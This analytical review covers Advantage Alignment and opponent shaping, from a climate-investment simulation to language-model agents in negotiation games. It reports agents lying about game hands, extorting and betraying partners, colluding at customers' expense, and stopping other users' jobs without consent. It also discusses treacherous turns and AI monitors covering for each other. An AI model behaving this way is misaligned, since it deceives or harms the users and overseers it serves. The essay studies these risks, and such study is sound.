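InvestESG is a simulation by Hou and colleagues of companies and investors under climate risk, usually with five companies and three investors over 100 years. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance standards. Each year the investors choose which companies to hold, and each company decides what share of its capital to spend on mitigation. Heatwaves, heavy rain and droughts strike at random and destroy capital. The probability of an event of type $e$ in year $t$ is

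$$P^e_t = P^e_0+\frac{\mu_e t}{1+\alpha\tilde\lambda_e U_t},$$

where $P^e_0$ is the initial risk, $\mu_e$ sets how fast the risk grows, $U_t$ is everything that all the companies have spent on mitigation so far, and $\tilde\lambda_e$ is the effect of that spending. A company bears the whole cost of its own mitigation and shares the benefit with all the others.

In their ICLR 2026 paper, Duque and colleagues found that this was not enough to make the default simulation a social dilemma. They gave some investors ESG preferences so strong that they hardly cared about profit, and the outcome barely changed. Mitigation at 0.5% of capital, the level Hou and colleagues had defined as cooperative, produced a total market wealth of about 3,500, compared with about 4,000 under selfish PPO agents.

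So the group added the multiplier α, which is 1 in the original. For a simplified version in which investors never move their money, they proved that α has three ranges. When mitigation has very little effect, it is not worth the cost even for the companies as a whole. When it has a very large effect, selfish companies pay for it anyway. In between is the dilemma, where mitigation would benefit the companies as a whole but not the company that pays for it. The proof does not show where this range lies in the full simulation. The group tried values of 1, 50, 70 and 100 and chose 70, where agents with different ESG preferences differed most clearly.

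At α = 70, agents trained with Advantage Alignment reached the highest total wealth, ahead even of PPO agents with ESG incentives. The final risk of at least one damaging event in a year was 0.48, the lowest possible because that risk exists before any warming is added. The agents also spent the least on mitigation. They shared the cost, paid when the risk peaked and then stopped. Capital stayed fairly evenly spread among the companies.

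Training on summed rewards worked with up to two companies and two investors but failed in larger groups, while Advantage Alignment still reached the same good outcome with up to ten agents. Exploitation cannot explain the failure, because every agent was trying to increase the total. Duque and colleagues suspect that the shared reward becomes too noisy for an agent to learn what its own action contributed. This fits poorly with their critic-lag explanation, which says that Advantage Alignment succeeds partly because it initially resembles training on summed rewards.

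In the comparison with PPO, the Advantage Alignment runs used self-play, with one policy for all the companies and another for all the investors, while each PPO agent had its own policy. The group says self-play made Advantage Alignment more stable and PPO worse, so they compared the best version of each. This is a fair comparison of complete systems, but it makes the cause of the difference harder to identify. Companies that run the same policy will tend to spend and grow alike, so some of the even spread of capital and the shared costs may come from self-play rather than the added term.

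In a dilemma over mitigation, selfish companies would be expected to spend too little, but the PPO agents without ESG incentives spent too much, and at erratic times. Advantage Alignment therefore seems to have done better at least partly through better timing and coordination, which is useful but is not the same as overcoming the temptation to let others pay.

Duque and colleagues write that their results could inform climate policy, and that adding α let the simulation capture the real-world dilemma. But α makes mitigation far cheaper. Hou and colleagues had set the original constants so that limiting warming to 1.5°C would take $2.3 trillion of mitigation a year. Only the product of α and total spending enters the formula, so at α = 70 the same reduction in risk would cost about $33 billion a year. The result is good evidence that the method can coordinate ten agents in a complicated environment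 with continuous choices. It is weak as advice to governments, because real companies do not share a policy or train on each other's profits, and the group reports no run in which a selfish company joined the others.

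## Language-model agents, manipulation and collusion

Unlike the networks in the earlier experiments, which began training with no habits, language models start with habits learned from human text, and these are often cooperative. To test whether the habits survive reinforcement learning, Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own reward in three two-player games. Every model became greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers renamed the moves A and B so that the models could not simply recall the game. All the models earned more than the greedy payoff at first, then gradually fell to it.

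Another game, Split No-Comm, is a text version of the Negotiation Game in which two agents divide hats, books and balls whose values are public. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Two agents divide ten coins, and each gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each agent sends one free-form message, and then both request coins at the same time. The hands and requests then become public, which exposes any lie before the next round.

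Two honest agents that give all the coins to whoever has the winning hand average 50 points each per round. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5. An agent that asks for everything from an honest partner averages 52.5 and leaves the partner with 25, so it gains only 2.5 points over cooperating while its partner loses 25. The greedy models learned to tell the truth about their hands and then ask for all the coins anyway.

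### Adapting the method to language models

Learned critics are often unstable in language-model training. A common substitute is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each with the average. In a game of many rounds this becomes too expensive, because each prompt contains everything that has happened so far and the model would have to generate new continuations from every point. Piche and colleagues instead played $K$ complete games from the same random seed, so that every game in the group had the same hands or item values. An agent's advantage in round $t$ of game $k$ is then

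$$A_t^{(k)}=G_t^{(k)}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k}G_t^{(m)},$$

where $G_t$ is the agent's discounted reward from round $t$ onwards. As noted earlier, these advantages average zero, which rules out critic lag as the source of any cooperation. The estimate is cruder than a good critic's, however. By round seven the games in a group have different histories, and an agent may get a positive advantage just because the earlier rounds went well.

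The other addition was a buffer of earlier versions of the agent, which served as opponents in half of the training games. This stops a policy from adapting only to its latest copy. Each version is a small set of extra weights on top of the same language model, so storing many of them takes little space.

The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with eight training runs per game. The table gives average rewards, with the first-named agent's reward first. The greedy and cooperative agents were scripts in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split they were language models, the greedy one trained on its own rewards and the cooperative one on the agents' summed rewards.

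| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Greedy with cooperator | 141.7, 68.3 | 50.6, 17.5 |

The averages include failed runs, since two of the eight runs in each of these games ended in greedy play. If those two earned the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, close to the roughly 128 and 50 that full cooperation would give. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate text and those used in training, after which the model stopped following the required format. This is an engineering fault that better software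 may fix.

The researchers also removed one component at a time, with three runs for each version. Setting β to zero, which removes the added term, made the agents greedy in every run of every game, even with the buffer in place. Removing the buffer lowered the reward in Split No-Comm from 111.4 to 82.7 but made little difference in the other games. Removing the seed groups lowered the reward in Trust-and-Split from 41.3 to 27.0 and also had little effect elsewhere. β needed tuning as well, and the best values ranged from 0.5 to 2. When β was too large, agents could increase the added term by doing badly, since two negative advantages multiply to a positive number.

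In a further test, a selfish learner trained against a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the learner began to exploit its opponent in Trust-and-Split after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. The learner also came to exploit GPT-5 nano in a single run. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because cooperation earned it more. The comparison is tilted in favour of Advantage Alignment because that agent had trained on this game and GPT-OSS-120B had not. Both exploited models also date from 2025. Still, the result is the best evidence so far that the learned policy gives a selfish opponent that is still learning a reason to cooperate.

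The method has not yet worked on a model family other than Qwen. All three runs with Olmo3 7B broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text, though Piche and colleagues had kept the settings they used for Qwen. The experiments also included only two-player games.

### From influence to manipulation

An agent that can influence its partner's actions could use that influence to benefit itself while harming the partner. Dan MacKinlay considers this risk in the essay on opponent shaping mentioned earlier, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025. He is hopeful about agents of equal ability, which he expects to settle into a stable truce because trying to dominate an equal takes a lot of resources and invites retaliation. As evidence, he points out that LOLA agents gained nothing significant by modelling their opponents as LOLA agents too. That result comes from very small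 games, so it is weak evidence about systems that can search for more elaborate strategies.

In the Commons Harvest experiment, Duque and colleagues trained five agents with Advantage Alignment and made the other two exploiters. MacKinlay also cites this experiment, but he reverses the roles and says that two shaping agents taught five others to conserve apples. The result shows a trained majority protecting itself, which is much less encouraging than a minority reforming everyone else.

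MacKinlay worries about unequal pairs, especially people facing stronger learners. He describes an experiment in which Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a network to imitate how people learn in simple choice tasks, trained other agents to steer that network, and then found that those agents could steer real people too. An agent rewarded for its own profit learned to build trust and then betray it, while one rewarded for fairness guided people to more equal outcomes. These agents did not use Advantage Alignment, but MacKinlay sees no reason to expect opponent shaping to be less effective on people.

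He also suggests that the added term could model a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates until it is strong enough to stop, but the formula fits this poorly. When an agent has done well, the added term favours moves that help its partner, so it discourages betrayal just when a treacherous turn would happen. If an Advantage Alignment agent did turn on its partner, it would more likely be because of the ordinary selfish part of the update, for instance near the end of a game when the partner can no longer retaliate.

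A different shaping method provides more direct evidence of manipulation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted M-FOS to language models as ShapeLLM. A "shaper" plays five consecutive 20-round games against an ordinary learner, which updates its policy after every game. The shaper sees a running count of past outcomes and updates only after all five games, to increase its total reward. It can therefore learn which behaviour now will make the opponent more useful later.

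In the ShapeLLM experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1 point a round each. The shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, so the opponent kept cooperating with an agent that almost always defected, although defecting would have earned it more. The shaper cooperated at first, then cooperated less, held that level for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and slowly stopped cooperating almost entirely. Yet in the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, the same method raised both players' rewards from 1.30 to 3.96. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* likewise describes the original M-FOS as able to induce cooperation but also to extort. The ShapeLLM results come from one model with two billion parameters, which chose between two moves and could not talk.

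Unlike ShapeLLM, Advantage Alignment trains agents in self-play. The partner is learning the same things, so extortion soon stops working, as in the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues. A developer who trained Advantage Alignment agents against weaker learners would lose this protection against extortion, and the added term might not replace it.

Even with self-play, the agents exploited unconditional cooperators, scoring 134.0 to the cooperators' 102.7 in Split No-Comm. The two greedy runs account for part of this gap. If those runs treated cooperators as the scripted greedy agent did, the other six still averaged about 131 to 114. In Trust-and-Split, the same calculation removes almost the whole gap. A reciprocal agent has little reason to be fair to a partner who never retaliates, and many users, or the assistants acting for them, may be such partners.

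### Cooperation at buyers' expense

Two shops that sell the same product are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both profit if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. If the shops cooperate, they are colluding, and their customers pay higher prices. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that reinforcement learning researchers usually see such cooperation as a success, while economists see it as harmful. They cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software raised profit margins only when several competitors used it.

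Bertrand and colleagues prove that agents can learn to collude without any opponent shaping. Their agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each move in each situation and picks the higher one. They remember only the last round and play against a copy that shares the same table. At the start both always defect, but the table overestimates the value of cooperating. Three steps follow:

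1. While both defect, the estimate for defecting falls towards what mutual defection really earns. Nobody tries cooperating, so its estimate stays high until it is the larger of the two, and both players switch to cooperation.
2. After a round of mutual cooperation, both still defect. This takes them back to mutual defection, so they alternate between the two outcomes, and the estimated value of defecting after cooperation falls.
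3. Once it has fallen below the value of cooperating, both go on cooperating.

The final policy is called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise, so if one player defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating. A second theorem covers agents that occasionally move at random. They reach a cooperative policy with high probability if the random moves are rare and the agents learn slowly. Networks trained with deep Q-learning also ended up playing Pavlov.

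The proof depends heavily on self-play. Two players that share a table always switch actions together, so without random moves neither ever defects while the other cooperates. The temptation to do so is what makes the game a dilemma. Bertrand and colleagues call the reliance on self-play their main limitation, though they cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperated most of the time.

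The result also needs a mild dilemma. Writing $r_{DC}$ for the reward from defecting on a cooperator, and $r_{CC}$ and $r_{DD}$ for the rewards from mutual cooperation and mutual defection, Pavlov is stable only if

$$\gamma>\frac{r_{DC}-r_{CC}}{r_{CC}-r_{DD}}.$$

The punishment lasts one round, so the discounted loss from it must exceed the gain from a single defection. The discount factor must therefore be greater than the gain divided by the undiscounted loss. That fraction is exactly 1 with the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used and with those that Piche and colleagues gave their language models. A discount factor is always below 1, so the theorem covers neither game. It does cover markets in which a seller gains less from undercutting than it would lose from a later round of low prices.

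Advantage Alignment would probably make collusion easier, since its purpose is to find cooperation where ordinary learning misses it. The added term counts the other players' advantages, but customers are players only if the developer includes them, which a seller has no reason to do. The same problem could arise if one AI system had to monitor another, because the two might do better by covering for each other than by reporting honestly. So whether training agents to cooperate is good for safety depends on which affected parties are left out of the game.

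### Who would use the method

Advantage Alignment needs every agent's rewards during training. A company that trains its model against copies of that model already has them, but rival companies training together would have to share their agents' rewards, and each could gain by misreporting them. Real users don't provide rewards either, so the practical route is for one developer to build games that resemble the disputes its agents will face. Nothing published so far shows that reciprocity learned in one such game carries over to another.

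The rewards in the table give a rough estimate of when that developer would gain from using Advantage Alignment. If all other agents are greedy, an Advantage Alignment agent does slightly worse than another greedy one would. It does better once about 2% of its partners also use Advantage Alignment in Split No-Comm, or 10% in Trust-and-Split. If the other agents are unconditional cooperators, a greedy agent earns more, and the share has to reach about 25% in Split No-Comm or 33% in Trust-and-Split. The case with cooperators may be closer to the present, since a selfish learner easily exploited GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano.

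These thresholds are optimistic because Piche and colleagues always paired agents from the same training run. Lee and colleagues found that separately trained agents cooperate much less well than copies do. A large developer whose agents often meet each other has the clearest reason to use the method, while a small developer has little reason to use it.

It is also unclear how many of the problems between today's agents come from selfishness. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested recent Claude, GPT and Qwen models in four environments where users' requests competed for a shared resource, such as a clinic's calendar. The teams did worse than the coordinator in every environment. When the users were researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their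 jobs, a Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and a team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30%, even though the agents could message each other.

Much of the loss came from passivity and missed messages. As teams sharing the budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In group orders and bookings, the agent that completed the purchase had almost always been sent the relevant request, but the request had reached it in time in only 47–67% of cases. Advantage Alignment would not make an agent read its messages, but blocking checkout until it had read them rescued 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs.

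Some of the behaviour does look like a social dilemma. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Reciprocity might discourage this, but only if the same agents meet often enough to retaliate. Runs with these takeovers usually had higher total scores, so the agents were sometimes improving the overall result at one user's expense.

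In other experiments, the agents failed because they were too similar. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari warned 50 GPT agents that others might follow the same routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching, so a more selfish choice would have helped everyone. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), for one model, giving each of nine agents a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from 6.00 to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12.

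Self-play does not create such differences. Sharing a policy seems to have helped the companies in the climate simulation coordinate, but training agents as copies could make the crowding worse when they need to make different choices.
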